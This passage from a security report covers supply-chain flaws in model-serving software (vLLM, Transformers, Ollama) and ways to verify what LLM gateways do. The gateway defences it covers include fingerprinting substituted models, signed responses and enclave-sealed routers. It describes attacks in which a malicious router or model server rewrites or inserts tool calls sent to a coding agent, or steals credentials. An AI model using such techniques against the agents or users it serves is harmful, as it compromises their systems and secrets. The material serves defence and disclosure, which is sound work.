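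Such a test would matter because vLLM changes quickly. vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* alone contains 584 changes from 270 contributors, 76 of them new to the project. A contributor who adds a model family tends to focus on getting it to run, and a component that won't load looks like a bug.

NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes another way a malicious model could run code on a vLLM server. The code that loads activation functions, the small formulas applied between a model's layers, had a security check written as an "assert" statement, which Python skips in optimised mode. Most operators don't use that mode, so this flaw exposed far fewer of them than CVE-2026-22807 did. Version 0.22.0 fixed the assert flaw.

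### The same switch in Transformers

Transformers, which vLLM relies on, has had similar flaws. Pluto Security found CVE-2026-4372, which let outside code run during an ordinary model load even with trust_remote_code off. The attack used a configuration field other than auto_map.

Transformers can download kernels, small packages of optimised code for operations such as attention, from Hugging Face, and an internal setting selects which one to use. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* explains that the library copied every field of a downloaded configuration into its own settings, including this one. A publisher could therefore choose the kernel package, and Transformers would download and run it without asking the user. The developers had evidently seen some danger in the setting, because the library removed it when saving a configuration, though not when reading one.

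The flaw affected versions from 4.56.0 until it was fixed in version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026. Attackers could exploit it only if the machine also had the optional "kernels" package. Pluto Security count about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the roughly six months before the fix, but only 1.7 million downloads of the kernels package. The smaller figure is a better guide to the exposure, although Pluto Security point out that servers with powerful graphics processors are especially likely to have the package.

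Users were slow to move to the fixed version. Pluto Security attributes this to the fix's quiet release, in a minor line of the release notes. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reported that the company published its account only on 4 June. By then, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

Another flaw affected Transformers 5.2.0 when it loaded LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes how a value in the downloaded configuration replaced the caller's choice for trust_remote_code. A model's publisher could therefore allow its own code to run even if the caller had disallowed it.

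Neither advisory describes an attack on vLLM. But an operator who tracks only vLLM's version could easily leave an old version of Transformers installed, so operators should check both versions.

### How common custom code is

Siddiq and colleagues measured how many shared models include their own code. They collected data on about 2.4 million repositories from five platforms and selected those with a custom-code tag or Python files whose names the loading libraries recognise. They included every repository on OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library.

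| Platform | Share with custom code | Number with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

An operator could therefore leave the switch off and still use more than 98% of the models on Hugging Face. The rest matter more than their share suggests, because they include well-known models such as DeepSeek-R1 and 64% of them are text-generation models, the kind an organisation is likely to put behind an LLM gateway.

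The researchers then looked for weaknesses in the code. Because repositories often contain old scripts that never run, they kept only the files a program could reach while loading the model, which reduced 128,487 Python files to 67,009. They searched those files for insecure patterns with Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL, and for signatures of known malware with YARA.

On Hugging Face, Bandit flagged 7.7% of the repositories with custom code, CodeQL 5.2% and Semgrep 4.6%. Most of these findings don't show an exploitable vulnerability. 78% of Bandit's warnings were about assert statements, which are usually harmless, although the activation-function flaw in vLLM involved a security check that depended on one. Semgrep's findings are more serious, because many concern pickle files or functions that run text as code.

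YARA flagged 7% of the repositories, but about 83% of its matches were for a 3D graphics file format, and many of the rest were for text associated with virtual machines. Siddiq and colleagues acknowledge that these matches are not clear evidence of malware. They also conclude that most repositories have weak defensive coding, which goes further than their data support, because even Bandit, which flagged the most, found something in only about 11% of the repositories across all five platforms.

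The study measures how many publishers could run code on a user's machine, but doesn't estimate how many do so maliciously. It cites earlier work in which a detection system called MalHug found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts.

### What platform scanners catch

As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five platforms with documented automatic scanning. It checks each upload for malware, dangerous pickle files and exposed passwords, and uses scanners from outside security companies. OpenMMLab relies on its maintainers to review contributions. None of the platforms isolates custom code when a user loads a model. Doing so would be difficult because the code runs on the user's machine.

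Siddiq and colleagues ran four scanners of the kind Hugging Face uses on the repositories they had collected. The scanners reported nothing in the code that runs during loading. The researchers explain that these tools mainly inspect saved model files, such as pickles, and not the Python files beside them. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a model's custom code is safe, and even weaker evidence for code in a second repository that the configuration names.

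Scanning also happens after the upload, so someone may load a malicious model before the platform flags it. Popularity is not a reliable sign of safety either. Pluto Security describes a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models in 2026 with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. It contained a program that stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys. Victims had to run a script themselves, which attacks using the flaws in vLLM and Transformers did not require.

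Hugging Face also gives some organisations a verified badge. The badge confirms who the organisation is, but nobody has audited its models.

### Who can start a download

In vLLM, the operator normally names the model when starting the server. Gateway tenants can choose only among the models the operator has registered, so an ordinary virtual key isn't enough to make vLLM download a new one. An attacker has to persuade the operator to load a malicious model, or tamper with a model the operator already uses.

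LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for a particular task, are an exception. vLLM can load them at a client's request while it is running. vLLM's *Security* warns that this is not secure and should be available only to trusted administrators. This feature is off by default, and an operator has to change two settings to enable it.

vLLM's own API key doesn't protect every function. The same documentation lists a function that updates the model's weights among those that need no key. A gateway in front of vLLM doesn't help if other machines can reach the model server directly, so a firewall should accept connections only from the gateway. vLLM also recommends a reverse proxy that forwards requests only for the functions users need.

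Other model servers routinely download models on request. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, lets a client ask the server to download a model by name, and by default it requires no login. This is convenient on a laptop, where Ollama accepts connections only from the same machine, but on a shared server anyone who can reach the address can choose what it downloads. LocalAI and Xinference can also install or start models at a client's request.

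Downloading a model is risky even when the model contains no code, as with CVE-2024-37032, a 2024 flaw in Ollama. A model registry sends Ollama a list of files, each with an identifier. Ollama used the identifier in a file path without checking its format, so a malicious registry could make the server write files outside its model folder. Wiz showed that this could give an attacker control of the server. Version 0.1.34 fixed the flaw. A gateway in front of such a server should forward requests to use a model but not requests to install one.

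If the owner of a Hugging Face account deletes it, another person may be able to register the same account name and publish a different model at the old address. Unit 42 demonstrated this in 2025 and called it "model namespace reuse". Scripts and configuration files that still contain the old name would then download the new owner's files, even if the operator changed nothing.

### Fixed revisions

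Hugging Face gives every version of a repository a commit hash, an identifier computed from its contents. An operator can tell vLLM to load the version with a particular hash, much like pinning a software package. If an attacker later takes over the publisher's account and uploads a malicious version, the server keeps loading the old one. If an attacker re-registers an abandoned name, the old hash won't exist in the new repository, and the download should fail. Specifying a branch such as "main" gives neither protection, because the branch points to a new version after each update.

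Before version 0.22.0, however, vLLM didn't apply the fixed revision to everything it downloaded. Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code* describes this flaw, CVE-2026-47155. With Kimi-Audio, vLLM took the main weights from the version the operator had chosen, but the part that processes sound from the repository's default version. For other models, the unpinned file could be an image processor or Python code. vLLM has a separate setting for choosing the version of a model's code, and it ignored that setting in some places too.

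OSV's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 6.5. The flaw did not bypass trust_remote_code, so an attacker could use it to run code only if the operator had allowed custom code. But a company that had reviewed one version of a model could have been serving parts of another, and its records would have been wrong.

The image processor for Kimi K2.5 was one of the affected places. It was also part of CVE-2026-4944, which vLLM had already fixed in 0.18.0. That fix addressed the trust setting but not the missing revision, which another researcher found later.

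A fixed revision can also be malicious, so someone has to examine the files before choosing the hash. Fixing the revision also doesn't protect the copies that a server keeps on disk. vLLM loads the contents of its cache folders, including formats that can run code, without verifying them, so only vLLM's own process should be able to write there.

### Internal mirrors

An organisation can keep approved models on its own storage and block model servers from reaching outside repositories. For CVE-2026-4944, Red Hat similarly recommends loading only trusted models and restricting access to untrusted repositories. The network restriction is especially useful because it works even where vLLM's code ignores the setting that blocks remote code. It would have stopped the server from fetching code from a second repository in an attack through CVE-2025-66448, and it would have blocked the kernel download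 in CVE-2026-4372.

A mirror also compensates for gaps in vLLM's revision pinning. If the internal copy contains only one version of each file, vLLM cannot accidentally load a newer one from it.

But a mirror can deliver malicious code that someone has copied into it. CVE-2026-22807 worked with local folders, so if a model's own repository contained its Python files, vLLM would have run them from the mirror too. The copying step therefore needs a check, such as holding back any model with Python files or an auto_map field until someone has read the code. This would affect about one in 57 models on Hugging Face, few enough to review by hand.

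The rule would not have caught the configuration field in CVE-2026-4372, because reviewers didn't know the field was dangerous. That is a good reason to combine the check with the network restriction. The main drawbacks are storage, since a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and delay for teams that want to try a model on the day it comes out.

### Signed models

A signature can show that a model's files haven't changed since a person or organisation signed them. It would expose a tampered mirror, an altered cache or a newcomer using an abandoned name, as long as the server knows whose signature to expect. The signature has to cover the configuration, tokenizer and Python files as well as the weights. Otherwise an attacker could leave the signed weights alone and add a line to the configuration. The Open Source Security Foundation publishes a tool that signs a list of fingerprints,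 one for each file in a model's folder.

As with LiteLLM's October release, a valid signature doesn't mean the contents are harmless. An organisation gets more from signing the copies it has reviewed itself and configuring its servers to refuse anything else, because the signature then records a decision by someone it trusts. This protection would still fail if a flaw in vLLM fetched code from outside the signed folder and the network restriction didn't stop it.

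### Loading in isolation

Isolation limits the damage if all of these checks fail. The operator runs the model server in a container or virtual machine that holds no provider keys, cloud credentials or publishing tokens and can't open connections to the internet. Code that arrives with a model would then have little to steal and no internet connection to send it over. A model server needs few secrets to answer requests, so isolating it is much easier than isolating the gateway.

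Downloading the model requires an internet connection and sometimes a Hugging Face token. A separate machine can do this, as long as it doesn't load the model. When a large model runs across several machines, vLLM doesn't secure the connections between them by default. Malicious code on one machine could attack the others, so the operator should put the whole group on its own network.

Isolating a malicious model server doesn't remove its access to the traffic it handles. Even without an internet connection, the server's code could insert a false tool call into a response, and the gateway would pass it on to a developer's agent. An organisation that has to use a model with unfamiliar code should read that code first, however well it isolates the server.

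## Checking what a gateway did with a request

A gateway can alter a response or substitute another model without the client noticing. Statistical tests catch some substituted models, but stronger evidence of what happened to a request requires signed responses or running the gateway sealed inside special hardware.

### Audits that found substituted models

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited what they call shadow APIs, which sell indirect access to models in places where the provider doesn't offer it. They started from the code behind papers at two 2024 conferences, then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses. They found 17 such services in 187 research papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 have since shut down.

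Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models on each of three popular services, for 24 combinations. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a model a set of crafted questions and compares the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.83%), the answers were closest to those of a model other than the one on sale. In three more, they were closest to those of the model on sale, but still unusually far from them.

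Some of these mismatches look like fraud. One service charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Two services sold DeepSeek's reasoning model but apparently supplied its non-reasoning one. Other mismatches would not benefit a dishonest service, so careless routing or an error in the test seems more likely than fraud. One service seemed to answer requests for GPT-4o-mini with the larger GPT-4o, and another seemed to answer requests for GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.

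Zhang and colleagues measured such errors by setting up six endpoints of their own, three that served the requested model and three that substituted another. LLMmap reported a substitution 3% of the time when there was none, and missed 5% of the real substitutions. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 endpoints serving the requested model would produce less than one false alarm on average, so chance errors can't explain 11 mismatches.

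But the tool can name only models in its reference set, and the name may be wrong. It matched "GPT-5" on two services to GLM-4-9B, another small open model. Those services were probably running a different model, because they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test on which the similarly small Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33%.

A correct match can also be misleading. Gemini-2.5-flash matched on all three services, but it scored about 37% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 83.82% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the genuine model but cut its reasoning short to save money.

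They also used Model Equality Testing, which checks whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model. It missed 18.67% of the substitutions in the controlled trial. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concludes that tests of this kind need many queries and still fail against subtle substitutions, such as a compressed version of the right model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer test aimed at such variants.

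Even a perfect test would cover only the requests it sent. A service can switch models the next day, or recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a few test questions daily or every few thousand requests, which makes cheating harder but can't prove that any particular response is genuine. The tests also need answers from the official model for comparison, but many customers use these services because they can't access that model. Some websites now offer to run the checks for them.

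Price is no guide to quality in the audit's data, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a connection.

### What a provider's signature would cover

If the model provider signed its responses, the client could check each one instead of sampling the service's behaviour. Liu and colleagues, who measured malicious routers, propose a scheme similar to DKIM, which email domains use to sign outgoing messages. The provider would sign the model's name, the name and arguments of each tool call, the reason the model stopped, and a random number (a nonce) that the client chose for that request.

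Suppose a coding agent asks for help with a failing test and includes a nonce in the request. The model returns a tool call that runs the test suite, and the provider signs it with its private key. If a router changes the command, it can't produce a matching signature. The agent's software checks the signature against the provider's public key before running anything, so it rejects the altered call. The nonce prevents the router from reusing a signed response to an earlier request. If the router had sent the request to a cheaper model from another company, the response would have no signature from the expected provider.

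Honest gateways complicate this because they often rearrange fields and spacing, which would break a signature over the exact text. *Rewriting the Response Path* describes a scheme called sign-c that first converts the tool calls and the stop reason to a standard form. The provider's side then signs

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

where s and t identify the session and the turn, q is the request, and c is the part of the response that the agent acts on. κ converts each to the standard form, and H computes a hash. The client works out b from what it sent and received, and accepts the response only if the result matches the signed value. Ordinary prose isn't covered, so a router could still change the explanation a developer reads. Agents that run code taken from the text of a response would need a wider signature.

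A router might also delete the signature, which works if the client accepts unsigned responses. The client therefore has to know in advance that the provider signs every response. It also has to get the public key by a path the router doesn't control, such as a direct connection to the provider or the installation package for the checking software.

The signature should cover the request as well as the response. Otherwise, as Flores (2026) notes in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, a router could replace the client's request but keep its random identifier, then return a validly signed answer to the replacement. Flores would add a hash of the request that the provider received. A gateway that removes phone numbers from prompts would also change this hash, so Flores asks the client to report mismatches rather than automatically reject the response.

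Guan (2026), in *AEX*, suggests that trusted gateways sign a receipt for each change they make. The client can then follow the receipts from its own request to the one the provider answered. Guan also deals with streamed responses, which arrive in pieces. The provider hashes each piece together with its position to get Hᵢ, then combines it with the value for everything before it:

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

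The symbol ‖ means joining the two values before hashing. Removing, adding or reordering a piece changes every later value, so one signature on the last value covers the whole stream. Signed checkpoints let the client verify the part it has received so far.

The computing overhead appears to be small. *Rewriting the Response Path* put its own signing program in front of five models and sent traffic through New API. The scheme rejected every altered response, accepted every unaltered one, and added 0.0167% to the response time. However, the researchers controlled both ends of the connection, and other gateways may reformat responses in ways they didn't test.

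### What a signature leaves open

Flores acknowledges that a provider can sign a false model name but notes that the customer would then hold lasting evidence of the false claim. Guan adds that a signature doesn't show which weights the provider used or whether it added hidden instructions to the prompt.

Signing also doesn't hide secrets in the request, so the sign-c scheme has a separate layer that encrypts the message between the client and the provider's side, leaving only routing details, such as the model's name, readable. The gateway could then no longer scan prompts for personal data or apply other content rules, and many companies use a gateway partly for those checks.

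Both signing and this kind of encryption need the provider's cooperation. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, rewritten on 2 October, still says that providers have yet to ship signing. Flores's proposal, dated 7 August, is an individual draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, rather than an adopted standard.

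### How AEGIS seals a router

AEGIS, a prototype router built by Xie and colleagues, requires no changes from the provider. It handles readable traffic only inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an area of a machine that the hardware isolates even from the operating system. The machine's operator can't read or change what is inside.

A remote client cannot tell from isolation alone which program the enclave is running, so the hardware computes a hash of the loaded program, called a measurement, and signs a statement that contains it. This process is called remote attestation.

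Before anyone uses the router, its operator publishes the source code and build instructions and records them in a public log that nobody can quietly edit. The client reviews the code, builds it, and saves the resulting measurement. A small program on the client's machine, called a sidecar, then does the following for each session:

1. It sends the enclave a fresh random number.
2. It receives a signed statement with the enclave's measurement, the random number, and a hash of the certificate for the encrypted connection.
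3. It checks the hardware maker's signature and all three values, and confirms that debugging is off.
4. It sends the prompt and the customer's router key only if every check passes.

The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old statement. The certificate ties the statement to the current connection, so the operator can't show the client a genuine enclave while receiving the traffic somewhere else. According to Xie and colleagues, earlier gateways of this kind let clients verify the enclave only after sending the prompt, when a fake gateway would already have it.

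The enclave decrypts the request, and the ordinary part of the router chooses which provider account to use. That part sends the enclave the provider's name and key but can't supply an address, because the permitted addresses are built into the measured program. The enclave then forwards the request unchanged to the provider over another encrypted connection and returns the response unchanged.

The operator still sees which customer sent the request, which provider account served it, the size and timing of the messages, the token counts, and whether the request succeeded. It needs some of this information for billing. The operator can also refuse to forward a request.

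Xie and colleagues tried the four attacks from the study of malicious routers: rewritten commands, substituted packages, attacks that wait for a trigger, and credential theft. All four worked on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS. Each attack depends on the operator being able to read the traffic, which AEGIS prevents.

The operator also can't substitute another model by changing the model's name inside the request. But AEGIS protects only one hop and assumes that the provider is honest. One of the three upstream services in the tests was OpenRouter, which is itself a router and receives the request in plain text. Protecting a longer chain would require every router on it to have an enclave and check the next one, which the prototype doesn't do.

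### Speed and size

AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay code running as an ordinary program added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave and the client's checks account for about 2 milliseconds. The delay grows with request size, to 52 milliseconds at 1 megabyte and 183 at 4 megabytes. Opening a session takes another 12 milliseconds. A model call takes about a second, so few users would notice the delay unless they sent large images.

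The sealed relay has 851 lines of code. Xie and colleagues also give a broader count, with 1,236 lines for AEGIS and 10,434 for the most similar open-source gateway. AEGIS is small partly because it leaves out features that many companies want. It doesn't convert between providers' formats, run hooks on the content or log prompts, so a company that wants to remove personal data would have to do so before the request leaves the client.

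A company could also use this design to protect its own gateway from intruders. Someone who took over the machine could not read prompts or insert a tool call the way Obsidian Security did with a LiteLLM callback. However, the unprotected part of AEGIS stores the provider keys, so the intruder could steal those.

### A signed record of the route

Because AEGIS builds its list of destinations into the sealed program, adding a provider changes the measurement, and clients have to approve the new version. Wang and Tian propose a gateway whose providers, prices and fallback rules can change without a new program. The program in their enclave reads these rules, and the client sends its own rules, called a contract, with each request.

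The contract lists the permitted routes, each with a provider, model, account and address. It also says which routes the gateway may try first, after which failures it may switch to another, how many attempts it may make, and which price list applies. The operator signs a policy in the same form, and the enclave allows only what both documents permit. If the operator permits routes A, B and C but the client permits only A and B, the gateway can't use C.

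Wang and Tian give an example in which the gateway must start with A and may use B only after a temporary failure.

| What the gateway did | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeded | Accepted | A may come first |
| A timed out, then B succeeded | Accepted | A timeout permits the switch |
| B succeeded | Rejected | B may not come first |
| A failed permanently, then B succeeded | Rejected | This failure does not permit the switch |
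| A timed out, then B's model answered from another address | Rejected | The contract does not permit that address |

A simple list of approved routes would have accepted the first four, which would let a gateway skip an expensive first choice and always use the cheaper fallback. The enclave also can't switch routes once it starts passing on a response, so the client never receives a mixture of two models' answers.

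After the response, the enclave signs a record of every attempt, the provider's token counts, the charge and a hash of the full response. The client checks the record against its own copy of the contract and the response it received. It also recalculates the charge:

charge = [pᵢ(nᵢ − n꜀) + p꜀n꜀ + pₒnₒ] / 1,000,000

Here nᵢ is the number of input tokens, n꜀ is how many of those the provider had cached, and nₒ is the number of output tokens. Each p is the matching price per million tokens, with pᵢ applying to uncached input. At prices of $2 for uncached input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output, a request with 10,000 input tokens, 6,000 of them cached, and 1,000 output tokens would cost (8,000 + 1,200 + 10,000) / 1,000,000, or $0.0192. The customer can compare this with the invoice, though the token counts still come from the provider.

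The design protects provider keys better than AEGIS does. The keys' owner encrypts them for the enclave, which keeps them only in memory, so the ordinary part of the gateway never has them. However, the owner has to supply them again after every restart.

In tests on a single computer without an enclave, the design added 0.442 milliseconds to the 95th-percentile response time when requests ran one at a time. Its peak rate was about 10,650 requests a second, 21% lower than a plain gateway's. Wang and Tian also ran it in a real enclave, where all 30 live requests finished with a record that the client accepted. However, the contract for each of these requests allowed only one route. They tested the fallback rules, the most distinctive part of the design, only with controlled provider responses.

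The record shows which model the enclave requested, but not what the provider ran. It arrives only at the end of the response, so an agent should wait for it before doing anything irreversible. Because the record contains a hash derived from the request, someone who has narrowed the request down to a few possibilities may be able to tell which is right. Customers should keep these records private where they can, though the gateway's operator also receives them.

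### Objections to sealed gateways

Both designs require trust in the hardware's maker. The prototypes use Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so a client has to believe Amazon's signed statement about what is running on Amazon's machines. This is still a large improvement for the customer of an anonymous reseller, and a company that already runs its gateway on Amazon's cloud wouldn't be trusting anyone new. Xie and colleagues argue that if a request goes through a router to an ordinary provider, some program in between must hold the plain text, so the customer can only choose which program to trust.

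Researchers have also broken enclaves by exploiting processor flaws and by watching how programs use memory. Both papers exclude such attacks from their guarantees. Breaking an enclave takes far more skill than reading a log file, so these attacks are a weak reason for an ordinary developer to prefer an unsealed router. They matter more for a gateway whose traffic is valuable enough to justify the effort.

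Timing leaks seem the more practical problem. The sizes and timing of encrypted pieces can reveal the length of each token in a streamed response, and earlier research has reconstructed text from those lengths. Xie and colleagues concede that a router's operator is unusually well placed to do this, because it sees every connection and can train a reconstruction model on traffic from its own accounts. The enclave could make every piece the same size, and the operator couldn't turn this off, but AEGIS doesn't yet do so. A client could reduce the leak by requesting complete responses instead of streams, but users would wait longer to see any text.

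Attestation shows which program is running in an enclave, but not whether that program is safe, just as a valid signature on LiteLLM's October release didn't mean the release was safe. If a company ran a vulnerable version of LiteLLM in an enclave, an attacker who exploited the flaw could run code inside the enclave and read everything there.

The best protection is to keep the sealed program small enough to review. Xie and colleagues planted ten flaws in a minimal version of their code and asked two coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, and neither raised a false alarm about the clean version. The result is encouraging, but real flaws may be subtler than planted ones, and someone must also check the toolkit, base image and compiler that the enclave depends on. Wang and Tian's enclave is probably harder to review than AEGIS because it does more, including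 building requests for each provider and calculating charges.

The objection that resellers have little reason to adopt any of this is harder to answer. A reseller who passes off a cheap model as an expensive one depends on customers being unable to check. Xie and colleagues reply that attestation gives honest operators a way to prove they are honest, and that organisations can refuse to use routers without it. This could work for companies with strict purchasing rules, but it seems much less likely to influence someone looking for the cheapest access on Taobao, who would have to install a sidecar and rely on a review of the code.

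Providers may also have mixed feelings about signing, because they prohibit resale and may not want to make it safer, but their business customers use gateways too. Companies that run their own gateways, along with large routers that sell to businesses, are the most likely early adopters of sealed gateways. Cheap resellers, where researchers have found most of the abuse, would probably adopt them last.
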